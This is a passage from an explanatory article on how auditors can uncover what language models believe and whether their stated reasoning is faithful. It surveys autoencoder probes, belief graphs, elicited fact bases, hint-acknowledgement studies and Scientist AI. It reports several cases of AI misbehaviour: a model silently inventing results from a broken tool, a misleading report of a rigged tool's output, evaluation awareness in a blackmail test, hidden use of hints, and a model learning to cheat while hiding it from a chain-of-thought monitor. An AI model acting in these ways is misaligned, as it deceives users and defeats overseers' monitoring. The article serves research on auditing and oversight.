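Researchers can also set up situations where they know what influenced a model, without training it further. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square. If its answer changed, the square had influenced the original answer, so this comparison tests a link in a reason log. Their improvements to the autoencoder did not help on this test.

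In another test, Qwen had to look up a record or check a status, but the tool it needed was broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which a judge took as a sign that Qwen knew the result was false. The scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare versions of the method.

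The verbalizer might also have described the records as "mock" because they looked like typical sample data, whether or not Qwen represented them as false. An investigator could check this by repairing the tool and having it return a real record in the same format. If the verbalizer still described that record as "mock", its descriptions would be poor evidence that Qwen represented the invented records as false.

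### When nobody knows the answer in advance

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The researchers had not planted any knowledge in the model to compare findings against, so they had to check each finding another way. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one conversation where the model switched to Russian, the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian at points in the user's message before the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

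Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such data. This is good evidence about where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal state was a belief that the user was Russian or only a tendency to reply in Russian.

The case of the rigged calculation tool can be written as a short reason log:

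| Line | Statement | Source | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is 491. | inferred from the question | |
| 2 | The tool returned 492. | input | |
| 3 | The answer to report is 491. | inferred | 1 |

The prompt told Opus 4.6 that users could not see the tool's output and instructed it to report results accurately. The descriptions had pointed to line 1 as the basis of the reply. They mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not been planning to deceive.

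They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, which supports line 1. When the model wrote its answer, these features competed with one for a number ending in 92, which came from the tool's output. The features for 91 had more influence, so the model gave the result of its own calculation.

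That premise was true, and the model reported the correct answer. The reply was still misleading, because the user had asked the model to use the tool and would assume that 491 came from it. The log also doesn't show why the model preferred its own number. The model may have judged that the tool was wrong, or the earlier number may have had a stronger effect on the reply. An investigator could give the model a calculation that it can't do without the tool, and have the tool return an obviously impossible result. If the model rejected that result too, that would suggest it was judging the tool. To test the link from line 1 to line 3, the investigator could suppress the features for 91 and see whether the model reported 492.

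### Whether a model takes itself to be tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

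To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader read the descriptions. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if even one description did. This rule makes false alarms more likely. If the grader wrongly and independently flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of the responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

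They then changed the conditions in three ways to see whether the measure moved as expected:

1. **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and Anthropic reports less than 1% for ordinary conversations.
2. **Changed activations.** The researchers compared activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested with those for a similar prompt that did not. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
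3. **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. The second manipulation does not rule this out, because the added difference may encode the topic of testing, which the verbalizer would then describe. The measure did sometimes respond to that topic, since the two conversations it flagged out of 50 internal programming conversations were both about designing evaluations.

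An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying a message's format independently of the evidence that it is a test. One message might be an exam question that a real student pastes in and says is homework. Another might look natural but contain a file name that reveals a test. The state should be stronger for the second message if it represents a belief about being tested, and stronger for the first if it represents an artificial format. To count as a belief, the state should also affect what the model does, such as whether it takes a harmful action that it would avoid in a test.

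The measure also can't be read as a credence, since awareness in 20% of responses doesn't mean that the model gives a 20% chance to being tested. It can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found fewer cases than the model's written responses showed, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. The suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens next to where the model wrote it, so its absence from the descriptions isn't evidence that the model suspects nothing.

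### From planted facts to ordinary beliefs

Bazzani and Mossing's results give a direct reason to doubt that success on planted facts carries over to other beliefs. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the verbalizer kept getting better at finding planted secret words but got worse at revealing when a book was written, which Qwen had learned to recognize in ordinary training. An auditor who used only secret words to decide how long to train would therefore choose a verbalizer that was worse at revealing a book's period than an earlier version. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstructing the activation.

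Planted facts can also be artificially easy to find. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model only on conversations about the secret. The secret then affected the model's activations so widely that the internal methods worked unrealistically well. They corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. They warn, however, that secrets that arise in longer and more varied training may be more spread out and harder to find.

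Comparing a model with its original has a similar limit. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that a verbalizer made for the original model still worked well on most of the lightly retrained models they tested, but it was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model whose further training included more than 5.5 trillion tokens. If a belief formed gradually in ordinary training, an auditor may have no suitable earlier model to compare with.

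Success rates on planted models are also a poor measure of false alarms, because every such model has something to find. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden aim, and a method detects 60% of these aims but also reports a hidden aim in 10% of the other models. In 1,000 models, it would find 30 real aims and report 95 that don't exist, so only 24% of its reports would be correct.

A planted belief can be harder to find than an ordinary one if the model has learned to deny it. The haulage model may never have learned to hide its expectation about surnames, so an auditor might expose that expectation without reading any activations, by submitting the same delivery twice with only the driver's surname changed. But an auditor who hadn't thought of surnames would still need a method that could suggest them, and a method's success at finding the word "gold" would be weak evidence that it could also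 suggest surnames.

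## Beliefs and reasoning that a model states itself

An auditor can also ask the haulage model what it believes and why. This doesn't require access to the model's activations, and the answers are already sentences. The auditor still has to check whether the answers are consistent with each other, and whether the model uses the stated beliefs and reasoning when it works out a reply to a customer.

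### Building a belief graph from answers

A single confident answer is weak evidence of a belief. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that adding interfering context to questions reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. It proposes testing a belief by checking whether the model also gets related facts right.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) was an early system that compared a model's answers with one another. It stores a language model's yes-or-no answers outside the model and corrects those that clash. The model answered questions about 85 animals and plants. It accepted about 98% of the true claims, but also so many false ones that only 54% of its "yes" answers were right. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. The researchers supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and a program called a constraint solver searched for the set of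 answers that best fitted both the rules and the model's confidence.

In a later system, REFLEX, the language model supplies the rules as well. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, describe how it builds a graph of statements for each question:

1. Ask the model for statements that together would make a candidate answer true.
2. Ask whether each statement is true, and record the model's confidence.
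3. Ask whether the statements imply the answer, and record the confidence in this rule too.
4. Do the same for each supporting statement, down to a fixed depth, and add the negation of every statement.
5. Use a constraint solver to find the most consistent assignment of "true" and "false".

A made-up graph with four statements shows how the last step works. To keep it small, it leaves out the negations.

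| | Statement | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is above 4 metres. | true | 0.95 |
| 2 | The bridge closes when the river is above 4 metres. | true | 0.95 |
| 3 | The bridge is closed. | false | 0.4 |
| 4 | The truck will be on time. | true | 0.3 |

The model also accepts two rules: statements 1 and 2 together imply statement 3 (confidence 0.9), and if statement 3 is true, statement 4 is false (confidence 0.8). Its answers break the first rule. For each option, the solver adds up the confidence of every answer it would change and every rule it would leave broken, then picks the option with the lowest total.

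| Option | Changed answers | Broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four answers | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change 1 or 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Change 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Change 3 and 4 | 0.4 + 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The solver therefore marks the bridge as closed and the truck as not on time. If the model's confidence in statement 4 had been 0.6, changing both answers would have carried a penalty of 1.0. The solver would then have kept all four answers, and REFLEX would have discarded the first rule. So the model's confidence about the truck can determine whether the finished graph lists the bridge as closed.

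Both studies take the rules whose premises the system accepts and measure consistency as the share whose conclusion it also accepts. In the example, consistency rises from 0 out of 1 to 2 out of 2. The table gives the reported results in per cent. The accuracy figures for BeliefBank are F1 scores, and the other three rows are the question sets used to test REFLEX.

| System and test | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, with solver | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, with solver |
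|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | 72.5 | 97.0 | 69.3 | 86.6 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The figures for BeliefBank include the effect of a second technique, which adds the model's relevant earlier answers to the prompt. When asked whether a swallow has gills, the model answered yes, but it answered no if the prompt first said that a swallow is not a fish. The solver alone raised the F1 score to 85.8, so it accounts for most of the gain.

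Consistency rose in every test, but accuracy rose substantially only in BeliefBank, probably because people had supplied its rules. REFLEX relies only on the model's own beliefs, which can lead the solver to reverse a correct answer. For example, the model correctly answered that river deltas can't always provide fresh water. But it also believed that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed its answer. BeliefBank made similar mistakes. Its model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because the model also believed that rats have tails and catch mice.

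### Whose beliefs a repaired graph contains

In the four-statement example, the repaired graph lists the bridge as closed, but the language model would still answer that it is open, because the solver changes only the graph and not the model's weights. Kassner and colleagues call REFLEX's explanations faithful because they match how the combined system reaches its answer. They say they make no claim about how the language model reasons internally.

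The repaired graph is therefore the right record for an auditor only if the haulage firm uses the combined system to answer its customers. In that system, statement 3 did lead to the prediction of a delay. If the language model replies on its own, the repaired graph describes a system that had no part in the reply.

The graph from before the repair is closer to the language model, but its links are still only the model's opinions. The model may agree that the river's level and the rule imply a closed bridge, yet have predicted the delay because it was Friday. The original graph also shows where the model fails to draw a conclusion from its own premises, which an auditor would want to know and the repair removes. For example, the model might accept statements 1 and 2, and the rule that connects them to statement 3, but deny statement 3.

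### A hundred million elicited facts

BeliefBank and REFLEX cover only the subjects that somebody asks about. To find out what else a model has stored, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) based each new round of questions on the model's previous answers in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They started by asking GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush as triples, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). They then asked about every named thing in those triples, and so on. The run took 27 hours and cost $3,500. The result, GPTKB, has had two later versions.

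| Version | Triples | Things described | Triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024), from GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025), from GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 94.5% |

The figures in the last column are not all comparable, because the checking method changed. For the first two versions, another language model judged samples of triples against search results. In 2024 it rated 7% as false and 61% as only plausible. For GPTKB 2.0, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had people check 200 triples.

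GPTKB 2.0 also attaches a description to each thing, so that facts about the city of Munich stay separate from facts about the film *Munich*. A language model rated 92.8% of triples true when it was given the description of their subject, but only 80% without it. This supports Lewis's decision to include the context in each entry.

Hu and colleagues chose the term "knowledge base" because it is common in their field, but consider "belief base" equally appropriate, since many of the entries are false or contradict one another. Of 318,000 triples about who is married to whom in the first version, only 8,000 were matched by a triple stating the same marriage from the other spouse's side. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, tested whether the questioning had missed the other triples. They asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 marriages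 from v1.5. It gave the right spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. An auditor who started from the other spouse would have concluded that the model had no belief about most of these marriages.

The answers also vary when someone repeats the question. Hu and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Each of the 52 runs in the largest group produced about 21 triples. Together, those runs produced 79 different triples, though some were paraphrases of others.

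Asking a model to summarize its own knowledge works even less well. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew of more men or more women, and it answered men, but GPTKB v1.5 contains 1.16 women for every man. ChatGPT may not have been running the model that GPTKB v1.5 was built from, but the example suggests that an auditor should collect many specific answers instead of a single general one.

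A fact base of this kind lists candidates for stored beliefs but lacks the links that a reason log needs. It also contains mainly facts about named things. If the haulage model expects delays for drivers with foreign surnames, this tendency might never appear, even among a hundred million triples.

### Written steps that the model needs

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks much like a reason log, but it can have two quite different functions.

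Suppose the haulage model has to work out when a truck will reach the last of nine stops, each with its own delay. The model may be unable to do this in one pass through its layers. If it writes a running total after each stop and reads it back, the written numbers are part of the computation, so changing "40 minutes" to "70 minutes" halfway through should change the final answer. But predicting a delay from a single closed bridge might need no written steps. The model could produce the answer "late" internally first, then write an explanation that had no influence on that answer.

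*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) decodes answers that a model has committed to before writing out its reasoning, and steers the model by changing them. An auditor without access to activations can cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have needed the written reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

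Even after a sentence such as "the bridge closes at 4 metres" is deleted from a model's written reasoning, the model can still use the same rule from its weights. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek et al., 2025) therefore removed the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights and tested whether its answer changed. This comes closer to testing whether the model relied on a stored belief, although, like any edit, it may also affect other beliefs.

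Text that the model needs can also be incomplete. The model might need the running total for the nine stops to reach its answer, while the driver's surname slightly raised its estimate of the delay at each stop. Every written number would then affect the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from the numbers that the surname had raised them.

### How often models mention a hint

To measure such omissions, researchers add something to a prompt that they know will influence the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

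In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, they trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

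Those prompts were artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that argues for "yes" both times has probably produced at least one of the arguments to fit its answer. They found rates of this kind of rationalization of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same model had failed to mention hints in three-quarters of cases, so neither figure can be taken as its general rate of unfaithfulness.

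Whether a model's written reasoning reveals its use of a hint also depends on how much work the hint requires. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with hints that models could use only after working something out. The written reasoning then almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. This is encouraging for long calculations such as the nine stops, but the surname is more like the professor's suggestion, because it can influence a model without any written steps.

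More recent studies examine which text to read and how to judge it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares what open-weight models write while thinking with what they write in their answers. A model might mention an influence in its thinking but not in its answer, which may be all a customer sees.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about the classifiers that decide whether a text mentions a hint. Suppose 40% of the texts mention it. A classifier that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give a rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%. A classifier that detects only 60%, with the same 5% of false positives, would give 27%. Two studies that use different classifiers could therefore report different rates for the same texts.

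### Whether a reader could catch a problem

A model is monitorable to the extent that someone who reads its chain of thought can predict or detect the behaviour that matters, such as cheating on a task. An auditor may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning for this, because a chain of thought can leave out many small influences and still reveal a plan to cheat.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and used a second model to check it for cheating. The second model caught much more cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought than when it saw only the first model's actions. But when the researchers penalized the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Training a model to write reports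 that people approve of has the same weakness, because it rewards how the text looks to a reader.

Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in "Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra" that the model's monitorability had decreased. A method of reading chains of thought that worked on an earlier model may therefore work less well on its successor. Before relying on the method, an auditor could test it again by giving the new model a false rumour that the bridge is closed, for example, and checking whether its reasoning mentions the rumour.

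### A program whose beliefs are formulas

Another approach is to build a system that can reach its conclusions only through readable statements. *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (Saparov and Mitchell, 2021) describes a program that reads sentences and stores all its beliefs as logical formulas. For "Alex wrote a book", it produces a formula meaning roughly that something has the name "Alex", something is a book, and there was a writing event in which the first wrote the second.

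The program then looks for a set of basic claims, or axioms, from which it can prove the sentence, and adds them to its theory of the world. To account for "Bob is a mammal", it might adopt "Bob is a cat" and "all cats are mammals". Many sets of axioms could prove the same sentence, so the program assigns each set a prior probability that favours reusing axioms. When it draws an eleventh axiom, it has only about a 1% chance, 0.1 / (0.1 + 10), of drawing a new one instead of repeating an earlier one. If a new sentence contradicts the current theory, the program can switch to another theory that fits all the sentences.

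An auditor could read the theory and the proofs as a reason log. Each link in the log would be one the program actually used, because the program can connect premises to conclusions only through these proofs. If the program mistranslated a sentence, the log would contain a false premise, but the auditor could see it.

On two sets of questions, the program did better than the systems it was compared with, without training on examples from either set. But it treats each sentence separately, so it can't link a pronoun such as "it" to something mentioned in an earlier sentence. It also requires the whole theory to be consistent, which takes a lot of computation to check, and no procedure can decide consistency in every case. Saparov and Mitchell presented the program as a proof of concept. Large language models handle far more varied text, but their beliefs aren't given as formulas.

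### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that combines a large trained network with explicit statements. It is meant to explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes the system's two main parts. An Explainer proposes statements that might account for the data, and a Predictor estimates how probable each statement is.

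Text written by people contains many false claims, and a network trained to continue such text learns to repeat them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses this by separating the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself. If a foreman wrote that a bridge is closed, the training data contain "the foreman wrote that the bridge is closed", which is true even if the foreman was wrong. "The bridge is closed" is a separate, unobserved statement, which the system has to consider as a possible explanation of what the foreman wrote.

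Suppose the bridge is closed on 10% of days. The foreman reports a closure on 80% of the days when it is closed and, by mistake, on 5% of the days when it is open. After reading his report, the Predictor should calculate

P(closed | report) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

It should be certain that the foreman wrote that the bridge is closed, but give only a 64% probability that this is true. A language model that had learned to imitate foremen would repeat that the bridge is closed.

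The system can then answer a question in two ways. It can estimate the probability of a late delivery directly, or it can average over the possible explanations. If the truck is late with probability 0.9 when the bridge is closed and 0.2 when it is open, the average is

0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.648.

The laws of probability require the two answers to agree. If the direct estimate were 0.4, the system would give different answers depending on how someone divided up the question. According to *Latent Coherence*, the proposers expect that direct estimates may be incoherent, and introduced the averaging partly for this reason. The study tests whether current language models have this kind of consistency without special training when they have to infer the unstated fact from evidence in the prompt.

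### What remains opaque

The averaged answer comes with something close to a reason log, a list of explicit statements with a probability for each. The arithmetic shows how much each statement contributed to the answer. The system calculates the answer from these statements, whereas a model can write a chain of thought that has no effect on its answer.

The probabilities come from a trained network. The log would show a probability of 0.64 that the bridge is closed, but not how the Predictor arrived at 0.64 instead of 0.3, or why the Explainer proposed a closed bridge instead of a broken truck. An auditor who wanted to know would face the same problems as with any other network. REFLEX similarly builds a readable graph on top of a language model, but doesn't explain the model's confidence in each statement.

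The proposers base their case for trusting the Predictor on its training objective. According to *Latent Coherence*, this objective reaches its minimum only when the Predictor gives the correct Bayesian probabilities, and it penalizes inconsistencies between the probabilities of unobserved statements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that this rewards both accuracy and honesty. It also argues that including "the bridge is closed" as a separate statement pushes training towards factual explanation and away from imitation. Nobody labels that statement as true or false, but the data and the system's prior assumptions determine how probable it should be.

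The same work, from June 2026, claims that with enough computation the Predictor converges to the correct probabilities for observable statements. It makes a weaker claim for unobservable statements, that the Predictor would correctly estimate whether a probability lies inside or outside a given range. If these claims hold, they are a reason to trust the output of a fully trained system without reading its internals. A real Predictor will have limited computation, so an auditor would still need to know how far it falls short of these results, particularly on statements nobody can check.

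Checking that the two ways of answering agree would help, but it wouldn't reveal every problem. Suppose that when the bridge is closed, the Predictor gives a late delivery a probability of 0.9 if the driver has a foreign surname and 0.7 otherwise. The averages are 0.648 and 0.52, and the direct estimates could match them exactly. If the Explainer never proposed a statement about surnames, both logs would list the same explanations and differ only in their probabilities. If deliveries by drivers with foreign surnames were late more often in the training data, perhaps because the firm gave them the worst routes, the correct Bayesian probabilities might even include that difference. The auditor could detect the difference by submitting the same delivery under two names, but would have to look beyond the statements to find its cause.
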